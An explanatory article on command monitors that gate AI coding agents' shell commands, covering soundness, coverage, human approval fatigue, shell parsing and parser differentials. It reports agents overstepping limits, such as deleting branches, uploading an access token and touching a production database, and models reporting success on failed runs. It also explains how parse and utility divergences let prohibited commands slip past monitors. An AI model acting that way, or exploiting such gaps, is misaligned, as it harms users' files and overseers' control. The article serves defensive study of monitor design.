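# Can a monitor know what an AI agent's shell command will run?

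## What a command monitor does and when it counts as sound

A coding agent is software that lets a large language model do programming work on someone's computer, such as reading and editing files, running tests and reacting to the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Agents do much of their work through a shell, a program such as Bash or zsh that takes a line of text and starts the programs named in it. A single line can delete a directory or send a file across the internet, so most agents come with a command monitor, which checks each proposed line before the shell receives it and returns one of three decisions: allow, ask or deny. An "allow" is in effect a prediction that the line, run on this machine, will do nothing the user's rules forbid.

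A language model only produces text. Some of that text requests actions, and the software around the model, which Anthropic calls the harness, carries them out. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests the command `npm test`, the harness runs it, and the output, which shows three failures, goes back to the model. The model then issues requests to read two files, edit one and run the tests again. Longer jobs chain dozens of such requests. The monitor is part of the harness, and requested commands pass through it before they reach the shell.

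If the monitor allows a command, the shell gets it at once and nobody reviews it. If the monitor asks, the agent waits while the user reads a prompt showing the command and chooses yes, no, or some form of "don't ask again". If the monitor denies the command, the shell never receives it, and the model gets a rejection message and typically tries something else. Agents are designed to look for another route, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, so a monitor often has to judge several attempts at the same goal.

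Products differ in when they ask the user for approval. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. When it cannot fully parse a command, it asks, which is one way to fail closed. OpenAI describes a Codex setting in which the agent works inside a sandbox (limits that the operating system sets on running programs) and asks only when it needs to go beyond those limits.

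### Why the commands need checking

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. The model was a cause in 168 of them. In 130 it took a wrong action, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 56 it ignored or lost track of an instruction, and in 21 it obeyed instructions that an attacker had planted in something it read, such as a project file or a web page, which is called prompt injection. The counts overlap, and public reports are a poor guide to frequency because people are more likely to notice a wiped drive than a copied password.

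Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. Agents there have deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. The company says the model was overeager and, in trying to help, went further than the user wanted.

An agent's mistakes and an attacker's manipulation pose different problems for a monitor. A mistaken agent writes the kind of commands that agents usually write, so a monitor that handles the usual ones well will stop most of the bad ones. An attacker, however, can influence the wording. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), which tested the monitors of eight production coding agents against Bash, assumes an adversary who controls the untrusted text the agent reads and the files in its project directory. Such an adversary can steer the agent towards a command that the monitor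 misjudges, so it hardly matters how rare that command is in ordinary work.

### A formal model

Li also gives a formal model and calls the monitor a "gate". A command is a string *s* that runs in a state σ, which consists of the project directory, the rest of the file system and the environment variables that the shell inherits. Eff(*s*, σ) stands for the effects when Bash runs *s* in σ without a sandbox: every program that starts, with its argument list, and every lasting change to the watched files. A policy Π sorts effects into permitted and prohibited. Li's read-only policy, for instance, prohibits all lasting file changes and any program outside a short list of inspection tools.

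A gate *G* then works in three steps:

1. It parses *s* with its own parser, which yields a list of simple commands, parse(*s*).
2. It applies its rules to that list and reaches a verdict, δ(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*)), which is allow, ask or deny.
3. If the verdict is allow, it hands the original string *s* to a shell.

The command `wc -l notes.txt` counts the lines in a file. The gate's parser finds one command, the program `wc` with two arguments. A rule lists `wc` as an inspection tool, so the gate allows the command. The gate then discards its parse and sends the original text to Bash, which parses it again. The two parses agree here, but nothing in this design guarantees that they will. All eight products in Li's study work this way.

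Li calls it a violation when a gate allows *s* but Eff(*s*, σ) contains at least one prohibited effect. This is also called a false allow. A gate *G* is sound for Π if it has no violations, meaning that for every string *s* and every state σ in scope, δ(*s*) = allow implies that Eff(*s*, σ) contains no prohibited effect.

A command's effects depend on the state σ, but the verdict does not. The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under "test", so the same text can do different things in two projects. A verdict based only on the text has to be right in every such state. Some monitors therefore use a little of the state. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, also called CARE, that stands between an agent and the shell. It has the locations of the project directory and the user's home directory and can check where file links lead,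 but it has no access to the user's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning.

Soundness also depends on the policy Π, which can leave out things people care about. Li's policy does not cover reading files outside the project, so a monitor could be sound for that policy and still let an agent read a private key stored there.

### Soundness is cheap without coverage

The term "sound" comes from program verification, where a verifier may answer "true" or "don't know" and is sound if its "true" is never wrong. A verifier that always answers "don't know" is therefore sound, and so is a monitor that denies every command. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, describes the same problem in testing, where a layer that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test suite made up only of bad input. Soundness is therefore useful only together with coverage, the share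 of permitted commands that the monitor allows without asking anyone.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, of which 90 have only permitted effects and 10 would break the policy. The false-allow rate is the share of those 10 that the monitor allows. The false-alarm rate is the share of the 90 that it denies or asks about, and coverage is the share of the 90 that it allows.

| Monitor | Permitted commands allowed (of 90) | Prohibited commands allowed (of 10) | False-allow rate | False-alarm rate |
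|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Narrow list | 60 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| Broad list | 81 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Allows everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The broad list allowed one prohibited command, which is enough to show that it is not sound. The narrow list made no errors on these 100 commands, but that does not prove it is sound, because soundness covers every possible string. The broad list's false-allow rate depends on the denominator. Its one false allow is 10 percent of the prohibited commands but only about 1 percent of the 82 commands it allowed, and a vendor could truthfully report either figure.

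Real monitors show the same trade-off. Li tested several of them under a read-only policy, using 161 read-only commands and 316 that were not read-only. The monitor in Roo Code, an open-source agent, held back only 4 of the read-only commands but allowed 12 of the others. The one in Codex allowed only 2 of the others but held back 37 read-only commands. ShellPlan, Li's own design, allowed none of the others and held back 12 read-only commands. Its coverage depended heavily on the workload. On one collection of recorded agent sessions, it allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps. On another, it allowed none of 108, because every command there began by changing directory, which ShellPlan does not support.

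A single summary score can obscure how many harmful commands a monitor misses, which is the error that matters more. Liu and colleagues report that CARE wrongly flags 0.91 percent of harmless commands and has an F1 score of 85.64 percent (F1 combines the share of harmful commands caught with the share of alarms that were right). Because their test set is balanced between harmful and harmless commands, these figures imply that CARE missed roughly 24 percent of the harmful ones.

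Testing can show that a monitor is unsound, but a clean record is only limited evidence that it is sound. Showing soundness requires an argument about how the monitor works. After setting aside five updates to Git's own index file, Li found no violations among 348 commands that ShellPlan allowed in recorded sessions. Li puts the true violation rate at no more than 1.09 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Jing's gate got all 61 cases in a fixed table right, but when Jing planted 50 different defects in the decision procedure, a wider set of tests missed four of them.

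### Asking a person

When the monitor neither allows nor denies a command, it escalates the command to someone else, usually the user. Escalation is a weaker safeguard than it looks, and designers are comfortable with a monitor that escalates a lot because it looks safe.

The commonly cited figure that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts comes from one sentence in Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample size or period. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 93 percent of prompts if 93 percent were for harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent and concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. More tellingly, it reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans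 Claude presents for approval, but 3 percent of individual permission requests.

An experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and partway through each session one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the study in support of a product that replaces the human reviewer with a classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, where they might have taken more care. Still, the true refusal rate would have to be much higher than the measured one for human review to be a strong check.

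In the invented example, the broad list held back nine prohibited commands. If the monitor asks the user about all nine and the user refuses them at that catch rate of 13.6 percent, about eight still run. None of those eight counts as a false allow by the monitor, even though the files are deleted.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Part of the problem is that most production prompts show only the raw command on a single line, the format that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks as the least informative. A user who sees `npm test`, like the monitor, can't tell what the project's test script contains.

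Poor coverage is therefore a security problem as well as a nuisance, because a monitor that escalates too often can lead users to stop reviewing commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when Codex stops too often, OpenAI's users switch to a mode without restrictions, write very broad allow rules, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with the approval prompts switched off.

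### Three questions inside one verdict

A monitor's "allow" verdict combines answers to three questions that require different knowledge. One command it might judge is `cp report.txt backup.txt`, which copies one file to another.

The monitor must determine which commands the shell will run. In this example, the shell will run one program, `cp`, with two arguments. The result depends on the shell's grammar and on expansion, in which the shell replaces variables and patterns with their values. Li uses the term "parse divergence" for cases where a gate allows a line because it identifies a command's start, end, or words differently from Bash.

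A monitor must also know what each program will do with its arguments. For example, `cp` overwrites `backup.txt` if that file already exists. The shell's grammar doesn't specify this behavior because each program has its own conventions. Li calls failures of this kind utility divergences, and all eight products had them. Each monitor allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55 test cases built around inspection tools whose arguments can write files or start other programs, even where its parse matched Bash's.

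Then somebody has to decide whether the effects are acceptable. Li settles this by writing the policy down in advance, and Jing does much the same, holding that a gate evaluates the action and not the intent behind it. In daily use, the answer often depends on what the user meant. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A monitor could parse the `cp` command perfectly and have complete information about `cp`, but that would not show whether anyone needs the old backup.

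## How a shell turns text into running programs

To predict which programs a line of text will start, a monitor has to reproduce what the shell does with that line. The shell takes about nine steps to turn the line into a running program, and nearly every step uses something that isn't in the text, such as a setting, a variable or the current contents of a directory. The steps below follow POSIX (The Open Group, 2024), the standard that most Unix shells more or less implement, though Bash and zsh both add a good deal to it.

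Suppose a variable `f` holds the file name `my notes.txt`, which contains a space, and an agent proposes the command `wc -l $f`. The command is meant to count the lines in the file.

### From characters to a command

The shell first splits its input into words and operators, such as `|` or `>`. A space normally ends a word, but inside quotes it is an ordinary character. The example yields the three words `wc`, `-l` and `$f`. Where the splits fall depends on the shell and the character encoding. *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2020) points out that dash, the small shell that Debian and Ubuntu use for system scripts, mishandles characters longer than one byte.

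An alias is an abbreviation that a user defines, such as `ll` for `ls -l`. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, places alias replacement in the same step as splitting the input into words, before parsing. The replacement text can therefore contain operators or keywords that change how the shell parses the rest of the line. The result depends on which aliases startup files and earlier commands have defined. It also depends on the shell, because Bash ignores aliases by default when it runs non-interactively, while zsh expands them.

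The shell then uses its grammar to sort the words into simple commands and group those into pipelines, loops and conditionals. The example is one simple command. The grammar depends on the shell's dialect and options, since Bash and zsh accept constructs that POSIX lacks, and some options turn constructs on or off.

### From a command to an argument list

Before expansion, the shell has only the text `$f`, not the variable's value. It then replaces variables with their values, `~` with a home directory, arithmetic with its result, and a nested command, written `$(...)`, with whatever that command prints. The result depends on variables, user accounts and the output of other programs. The shell has to run a nested command to expand it, so a program can start and finish before the shell has worked out the arguments of the program at the front of the line. Because expansion can run programs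 and set variables, a monitor can't safely expand a line just to see the result.

Next comes word splitting. The value of `f` has a space in it, and Bash splits it there. Bash splits the results of unquoted expansions at any character in a variable called `IFS`, normally space, tab and newline. By default, zsh doesn't split the values of variables at all. The same line therefore gives `wc` different arguments in the two shells:

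| Command | Arguments after `-l` in Bash | Arguments after `-l` in zsh |
|---|---|---|
| `wc -l $f` | `my` and `notes.txt` | `my notes.txt` |
| `wc -l "$f"` | `my notes.txt` | `my notes.txt` |

In Bash, the unquoted form makes `wc` look for two files. If neither exists, it prints two errors. If the directory contains an unrelated `notes.txt`, the user gets the length of the wrong file. Double quotes around `$f` prevent splitting, so the shells agree. Other mistakes about expansion can do more harm. Greenberg and Blatt cite one in a script for Steam, the games service, that wiped users' hard drives.

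After splitting, the shell replaces an unquoted filename pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of all matching files, so the argument list depends on which files exist at that moment. If none match, Bash passes the pattern itself to the program, while zsh by default reports an error and doesn't start the program. The `noglob` option turns this replacement off. After handling patterns, the shell removes the quotes from the words.

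Redirection can send a program's output to a file. In `wc -l "$f" > count.txt`, the shell opens `count.txt` before it starts `wc`, and normally empties the file if it already exists. The shell does not pass the name `count.txt` to `wc`. A rule that allows the command because `wc` only reads files would miss this write. The effect on the file depends on whether it already exists, whether it is a link to another file, and whether the user has set an option that prevents overwriting.

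The shell must still find the program. It first looks for a function or built-in command named `wc`. If it finds neither, it searches the directories listed in the variable `PATH` and runs the first match. The result therefore depends on function definitions, `PATH` and the contents of those directories. On most machines, the usual `wc` program runs. But if a startup file defines a function named `wc`, that function runs instead, and the command's text doesn't show the difference.

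Finally, the shell makes a copy of itself, and the copy calls `execve`, a system call that replaces it with the program. The call passes the program's location, its argument list and the environment variables. With the quoted form, `wc` gets `my notes.txt` as one string, with no trace of the quotes or the variable. What `wc` does next can still depend on the environment, the current directory and any files the shell left open for it.

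Even the order of the steps can vary between shells. When a line contains assignments and redirections but no program, POSIX lets a shell process either first. Greenberg and Blatt report that Bash and ksh, another long-established shell, process the assignments first.

### Why ordinary parser generators don't fit

Debian packages come with small shell scripts that run with full administrator rights during installation. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (*Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, 2017) wanted to verify these scripts automatically, so they needed a parser they could trust.

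Programmers usually build a parser in two parts. A lexer splits characters into tokens, such as words and operators, and the parser proper arranges the tokens in a tree. Tools such as the classic Lex and Yacc can generate both parts from short formal descriptions. Anyone can check these descriptions against the language standard, which is a good reason to trust a generated parser over thousands of lines of handwritten code. Shell breaks two assumptions behind this design, that the lexer can work without information from the parser and that both can work without running the program.

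A word such as `for` is a keyword only where the grammar expects one. It opens a loop in `for i in a b; do echo $i; done`, but in `ls for i in a b` it is the name of a file to list. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in the talk *Parsing [S]hell*, give a legal loop that reuses its own keywords as ordinary words: `for do in for do in echo done; do echo $do; done`. It prints the words for, do, in, echo and done, one per line. A newline can also have four meanings, depending on where it falls. The lexer therefore needs the parser's current state to classify what it has just read.

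Existing shells work around this with handwritten code. Jeannerod and colleagues counted 1,569 lines of C in dash's parser and roughly 5,000 lines that Bash adds to a generated core. Their own parser, Morbig, uses a grammar copied directly from the standard and needs about 250 extra lines, though it is written in a terser programming language and handles a smaller dialect than Bash. When Morbig reaches a word that might be a keyword, it first tries to parse it as one. If that produces a syntax error, Morbig returns to its earlier state and parses the word as an ordinary one.

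That technique doesn't address the other broken assumption. A shell reads a command, runs it, and only then reads the next. A command can change the settings the shell uses to read later commands, so the structure of a script's last line may depend on what happened when its first line ran.

### The alias proof and two replies

Jeannerod and colleagues use this to prove that nobody can parse every shell script without running it. In the version from the talk, a script runs a program called `./foo`, then makes `mystery` an alias for `for` if the program succeeds, or for an empty string if it fails. The next line is `mystery i in a b; do echo $i; done`. If `./foo` succeeded, that line is an ordinary loop. If it failed, the line begins with the word `i`, so the `do` isn't part of a loop and the shell reports a syntax error.

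A parser that runs nothing would have to determine whether `./foo` succeeds. But `./foo` can be any program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will succeed. So the problem of deciding whether a script is grammatical is undecidable, and no algorithm can build the tree for every script. The built-in command `eval` causes similar trouble because it assembles a string while the script runs and then executes it as a command.

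The proof needs an alias defined inside a conditional, which few people write. A parser can track aliases that a script defines unconditionally, so Morbig accepts these and rejects the rest. Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen (2018), in *Morbig*, say it parses a "well-defined and realistic subset" of the language. The subset is realistic for Debian, where Jeannerod and colleagues examined 31,521 POSIX scripts and found two alias definitions, both unconditional, and 30 scripts that used `eval`. Morbig parsed 31,484 of the scripts, or 99.88 percent.

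That figure counts the scripts that Morbig accepted, and a parser can accept a script and build the wrong tree. Morbig's developers acknowledge this, and in a 2018 slide they answered the question of whether they trust Morbig yet with "Of course NO!" For a monitor, a wrong tree is worse than a rejection, because the monitor can block a command it can't parse. Debian's maintainers also weren't trying to confuse anyone, but an attacker steering an agent might be.

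*How to Parse Shell Like a Programming Language* (2019) claims that "almost all of bash can be statically parsed", meaning parsed without data that exists only at run time. It comes from Oils, a project to build a better shell that can still run Bash scripts. *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016) explains the exception, which is array keys. Bash arrays can have either numbered or named slots. In `a[b+2]=x`, the text `b+2` is a sum if `a` has numbered slots and a name if it has named ones, and a script can choose between the two while it runs. OSH, the project's Bash-compatible shell, removes the ambiguity by requiring quotes around names.

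The 2016 post calls this the only Bash construct that nobody can parse before the script runs. That is hard to reconcile with the alias proof, unless one assumes Bash's default of ignoring aliases in scripts. Still, OSH is decent evidence for the "almost all". *Parsing 183,000 Lines of Git's Shell Source Code* (2016) reports that OSH could parse all that code with two issues left. By 2019, OSH ran thousands of lines of scripts from Linux distributions. It left a few pieces until run time, including regular expressions and an extended form of filename pattern.

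### One command in a fresh shell

The alias proof and the array example both concern scripts in which one command changes how the shell reads another. An agent's command is often a single line, and if it runs in a new shell, no earlier command has changed how that shell reads it. Bash also reads a complete line before running any part of it, so an alias defined on a line can't change how Bash reads that line. If a monitor knows the shell's version, options and alias table (preferably empty), it can tell from the text which words are keywords, where each command ends and which commands sit inside others. Array keys and `eval` are exceptions, which a monitor can escalate. Undecidability therefore doesn't prevent a monitor from correctly parsing an ordinary one-line command.

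Even when a monitor can tell how the shell will parse a command, it may not be able to tell what arguments the command will receive. `wc -l $f` always parses the same way, but its argument list depends on the value of `f`, and the argument list of `wc -l *.txt` depends on which files are in the current directory.

The shell isn't always fresh, either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, inspected the source code of six agent systems and found almost as many ways of delivering a command:

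- Codex passes it as a string to a shell, using the option `-c` or `-lc`.
- SWE-agent sends it into a Bash session that stays open.
- Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, enters it into an interactive shell.
- LangChain's shell tool writes it to a shell's input.
- AutoGen saves generated code in a temporary file and runs the file.
- The OpenHands code splits it into an argument list and starts the program with no shell at all.

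In a session that stays open, an alias or function defined ten commands ago still applies, and a monitor that reads only the current line will miss it. Settings from outside the command can also affect a new shell. The `l` in `-lc` makes it a login shell, which reads the user's profile files before it runs the command.

### Where real shells disagree

A monitor that models the later stages needs an exact description of them, and POSIX doesn't provide one. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" in the standard and 17 of "undefined". They responded by writing Smoosh, a formal semantics for the POSIX shell. Its rules take the shell's state and a command and give the next small step. The state includes variables, functions, aliases, options, the current directory and running jobs.

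The rules are executable, so Smoosh works as an actual shell and can be compared with other shells by running the same scripts in each. Smoosh can also simulate the operating system and show each step of an expansion without touching a real file. The simulation falls short of what a monitor needs because it can't run external programs, doesn't track what files contain, and follows only one path through a script. Smoosh also uses dash's parser, so its rules apply only after the text has become a syntax tree and can't independently check how the shell reads that text.

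Greenberg and Blatt ran their shell, Smoosh, and several others on 418 tests from the official POSIX suite. Smoosh passed them all. Bash failed 4, dash 20, yash 22, ksh 23 and mksh 35, while zsh couldn't run the suite. On 161 tests that Greenberg and Blatt wrote themselves, Smoosh again had no failures, Bash had 30 and zsh had 52. These results deserve less weight, because Greenberg and Blatt wrote both the tests and Smoosh, and they concede that some tests require particular error messages. The shell versions in both comparisons are also several years old.

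Different shells can run the same code differently. If a loop calls a function that contains `break`, the command for leaving a loop, most shells stay in the loop, but zsh and the old version of Bash that comes with macOS leave it. If a function declares a local variable with the same name as a read-only one, dash treats this as an error, Bash silently ignores the declaration, and zsh allows it.

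Even a single shell can behave differently depending on its mode. Bash enters a stricter mode when it starts under the name `sh`, and it has 4 failures on the official suite in that mode, compared with 8 outside it. A monitor therefore has to model a particular version of a particular shell, running in a particular mode.

### When a second shell reads the command

Some commands pass through two shells. An agent working on a remote machine may write `ssh host "..."`. The local shell processes the quoted text first, and the remote shell then processes the result. Commands for containers and automated builds often pass through two shells in a similar way.

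The running example shows what can go wrong. As a complete command, `f="my notes.txt"; wc -l "$f"` is correct. Now suppose some software pastes it, unchanged, between double quotes:

`bash -c "f="my notes.txt"; wc -l "$f""`

The outer shell treats the quote before `my` as the end of the string, so the inner shell receives only `f=my` as its program. The inner shell sets the variable and exits successfully. The rest of the text becomes an extra argument that the inner shell doesn't run, so it never counts any lines.

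QuoteBench, published in August 2026, measures how often this happens. It has 56 tasks covering 14 kinds of operation, such as writing a file with exact contents, renaming files or making a Git commit. Each kind has one plain task and three with awkward text, such as mixed quotes, dollar signs or leading dashes. QuoteBench calls the awkward tasks "hostile", but no attacker wrote them. Li and colleagues chose the task types after studying failures in their own agent sessions and in public bug reports.

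For each task, a model gets one attempt to write a single Bash command, and a checker inspects the resulting files, arguments or Git history. The researchers ran each stored command directly and then again inside the double-quoted wrapper. Because the command was identical both times, the added parser accounts for the difference in results. In a further test, they told the models about the wrapper and had them write new commands for it.

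| Model | Run directly | Same command, added parser | New command, model told of the parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Opus-5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% |
| Opus-4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |

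The added parser lowered every model's score by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Scores fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points even on the plain tasks, so awkward text wasn't the only cause. Of the 415 commands that worked when run directly, 292 failed in the wrapper. Depending on the test condition, 23 to 47 percent of failing runs reported success, as the one in the example did.

Six of the eight models recovered much of the loss when told about the wrapper, but their new commands did worse than the originals when run directly. At their best settings, GPT-5.5, Opus-5 and Fable-5 completed all 56 tasks through the wrapper, so a capable model can write commands for two parsers if it knows about both.

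The wrapper deliberately omits proper escaping, which would mark special characters so that the outer shell treats them as ordinary text. QuoteBench doesn't estimate how common such wrappers are, but the same problem occurs with a real `ssh` connection. When the same commands were sent through one, seven of the eight models lost exactly as much as before, and the eighth differed by one task. Adding proper escaping to the software that wraps the command is a simple fix that makes every command give the same result as when run directly.

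QuoteBench's result bears on where a monitor should check commands, although the benchmark contains no monitor and its failures are broken tasks, not policy violations. If a monitor approves the model's text before other software pastes it into a second shell, the machine may run a different program from the one approved. The monitor therefore has to check the string after the last wrapper is added. If the agent wrote the wrapper itself, the monitor has to parse the text once for each shell that will read it. Checking the model's original text more carefully helps little. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for mistakes in shell code, flagged only 34.6 percent of the commands that failed solely because of the wrapper, since each was well formed as the model wrote it.

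## What language theory says about two parsers agreeing

A command monitor depends on its parser reading a command the way the shell will. Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of computer security, has studied this kind of dependence since about 2011, mainly in network protocols and file formats. It uses the mathematics of formal languages. A well-known result in that field is that no algorithm can tell, for every pair of grammars, whether they describe the same inputs. This result doesn't rule out a sound monitor for shell commands, although the mathematics does limit how much such a monitor can allow.

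### Input as a language

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that describes the set. Valid dates form a language, and so do valid shell commands. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) attributes much of computer insecurity to input languages that are badly specified or too complicated to check.

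The remedy that Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), propose has three rules:

1. Define the acceptable input exactly, with a grammar.
2. Keep the grammar as simple as the job allows.
3. Check the whole input against the grammar before any other code acts on it.

Under the third rule, a dedicated parser either rejects the input or turns it into structured data, such as a tree. According to *LangSec*, the movement's undated mission statement, the rest of the program should then use only the structured data, never the raw text. Li describes coding agents doing the opposite when they check one parse and then pass the raw text to a shell.

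Sergey Bratus, a co-founder of LangSec, explains the strictness in Farrow (2020), *Interview with Sergey Bratus*. An engineer designs a bridge for a known range of wind speeds, but a parser has to handle any string that anyone sends it, and nobody can test every string. Safety therefore depends on predicting the parser's behavior by reasoning, which people can do reliably only for fairly simple parsers.

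Momot and colleagues use the term shotgun parsing for the opposite practice, scattering input checks through the code that acts on the input in the hope that one of them will catch each bad case. Suppose a program imports an address book with 1,000 entries and checks each entry just before saving it. If entry 600 is malformed, the program stops with 599 entries already saved, whereas a program that checked the whole file first would have saved none. Shells also mix reading and acting by design, so a syntax error near the end of a script often appears after most of the script has run.

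To estimate how much these habits matter, Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that LangSec's rules for handling input would have prevented 35 of them, and they attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The 12 that the rules would not have prevented mostly concerned cryptography or the timing of parallel tasks. Momot and colleagues advocate LangSec, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

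### One record, two readings

A parser differential is a case in which two parsers read the same input differently. Suppose a library lets people book rooms by sending a short record in JSON, a common text format for data:

`{"room": "Garden", "seats": 4, "room": "Tower"}`

The record sets `room` twice. A checking program keeps the first value, confirms that the Garden room is free and approves the booking. It then passes the original record to a booking program, which keeps the last value and reserves the Tower room, even though neither program has checked whether that room is free.

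Testing either program alone might never reveal a problem, because keeping the first value and keeping the last are both reasonable choices. The library could fix this by making both programs reject repeated keys, or by having the checker pass on the room it checked instead of the original text.

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith, 2023) notes that the JSON standard recommends unique keys but doesn't require them. Web addresses can also set the same parameter twice. When one does, Go's standard library returns the first value, while Django, a Python web framework, returns the last. Both projects document their choice, so neither has a bug in the usual sense.

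A similar disagreement on Android meant that an attacker could get unsigned code onto a phone inside a package that had passed the signature check. An Android app arrives as a ZIP archive, and the ZIP format allows two files with the same name. The code that verified an app's signature used one of the two files, and the code that installed the app used the other.

Website certificates were the best-known example some years earlier. A certificate ties a site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name, and a browser later reads the name and trusts the signature. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed that the authority's software and the browser could read different names from the same data. An authority might approve an obscure site that belonged to the applicant, while browsers took the certificate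 as proof that they had reached a famous one. Momot and colleagues counted more than 20 differentials in that work. Like a command monitor, the authority approved its own reading of a text that other software would read again.

Researchers still find such cases. At the LangSec (2026) workshop, Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas presented PickleFuzzer, a tool that checks whether Python's three modules for interpreting its "pickle" format agree. People often use pickle files to save machine-learning models. Loading one can run code, so model-hosting sites scan the files for anything malicious. PickleFuzzer generates files, gives each one to all three modules and compares the results. It found 14 new discrepancies, and an attacker could use four of them to get past scanners like those on the hosting site Hugging Face.

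Ali and Smith traced 18 known differentials to their causes, which they sorted into eight groups:

- ordinary programming mistakes, such as reading a large positive number as a negative one
- disagreement about which character ends a field
- an error in one format that spreads to another, such as a fault in decoding characters that changes where an XML message ends
- different ways of tidying the input into a standard form
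- a feature that only one of the two programs supports
- input whose meaning is unclear, such as a repeated key
- a display that a person reads differently from the computer
- a vague specification, or several specifications for one format

The survey uses examples chosen to illustrate the causes, so it doesn't show which causes are most common. Its main finding is that many real differentials involve invalid input, whereas earlier researchers had pictured a valid input that two parsers accept but turn into different trees. Both parsers should have rejected the invalid input, but they accepted it and filled in the gaps differently. That is a good reason for a command monitor to fail closed on malformed text instead of guessing what it means.

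Comparing trees would also have missed some cases. At GitLab, a code-sharing site, a front server and the application behind it could parse a web request into the same parts, but only the application supported a header that changed the request's type. A monitor has the same problem if it identifies every word of a command correctly but doesn't know what one of the options does.

### Which questions an algorithm can settle

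Membership is the question of whether a given string belongs to a given language, such as whether a line of text is a valid command. Equivalence is the question of whether two grammars describe the same set of strings. A question is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every input.

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages into classes by how powerful a grammar they need. Each class contains all the simpler ones. The answers below combine results from Sassaman and colleagues and from *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a paper by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith from the 2026 workshop. Each example belongs to its own class but to no simpler one.

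| Class | Example | Membership | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | `wc -l` followed by one plain file name | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Brackets nested to any depth, all properly closed | Decidable | Decidable |
| Context-free | Strings of letters that read the same backwards | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | Text whose last line must repeat its first line, whatever that is | Decidable | Undecidable |
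| Recursively enumerable | Computer programs that eventually stop | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A language is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can recognize it. To compare two such machines, an algorithm runs them side by side on the same characters and notes every pair of states they can reach together. A machine with 10 states and one with 12 have at most 120 pairs between them, so the search always ends. The languages differ if one machine accepts and the other rejects in any of the pairs reached, and otherwise they are the same.

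**Deterministic context-free languages.** These need a machine with a stack, a memory that it can read and change only at the top. The stack lets the machine track nesting, such as one `$(...)` inside another. Because the stack can grow without limit, there is no longer a finite list of situations to compare. Mathematicians did not prove until 1997 that equivalence is decidable for this class. Momot and colleagues concede that the method is "hardly practical" for developers who want to verify real parsers.

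**Context-free languages in general.** Here the machine may also guess. To recognize a string that reads the same backwards, for example, it has to guess where the middle is. Guessing makes equivalence undecidable, and the usual proof goes as follows:

1. Take any computer program and imagine a complete written record of its run, from the first step to the moment it stops.
2. A string fails to be a correct record if it has at least one mistake in it. A machine that can guess only has to guess where the mistake is and use its stack to check that spot.
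3. The strings that are not correct records therefore form a context-free language, and an algorithm can write a grammar for it from the program's text.
4. If the program never stops, it has no complete record, so this grammar describes every possible string. If the program does stop, the grammar leaves out at least one string.
5. An algorithm that could always compare two context-free grammars could compare this one with a grammar for all strings, and so determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

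Membership is decidable for context-free languages, so a monitor with a context-free grammar can always check whether a command fits that grammar. But no general procedure can confirm that another parser's grammar describes the same commands.

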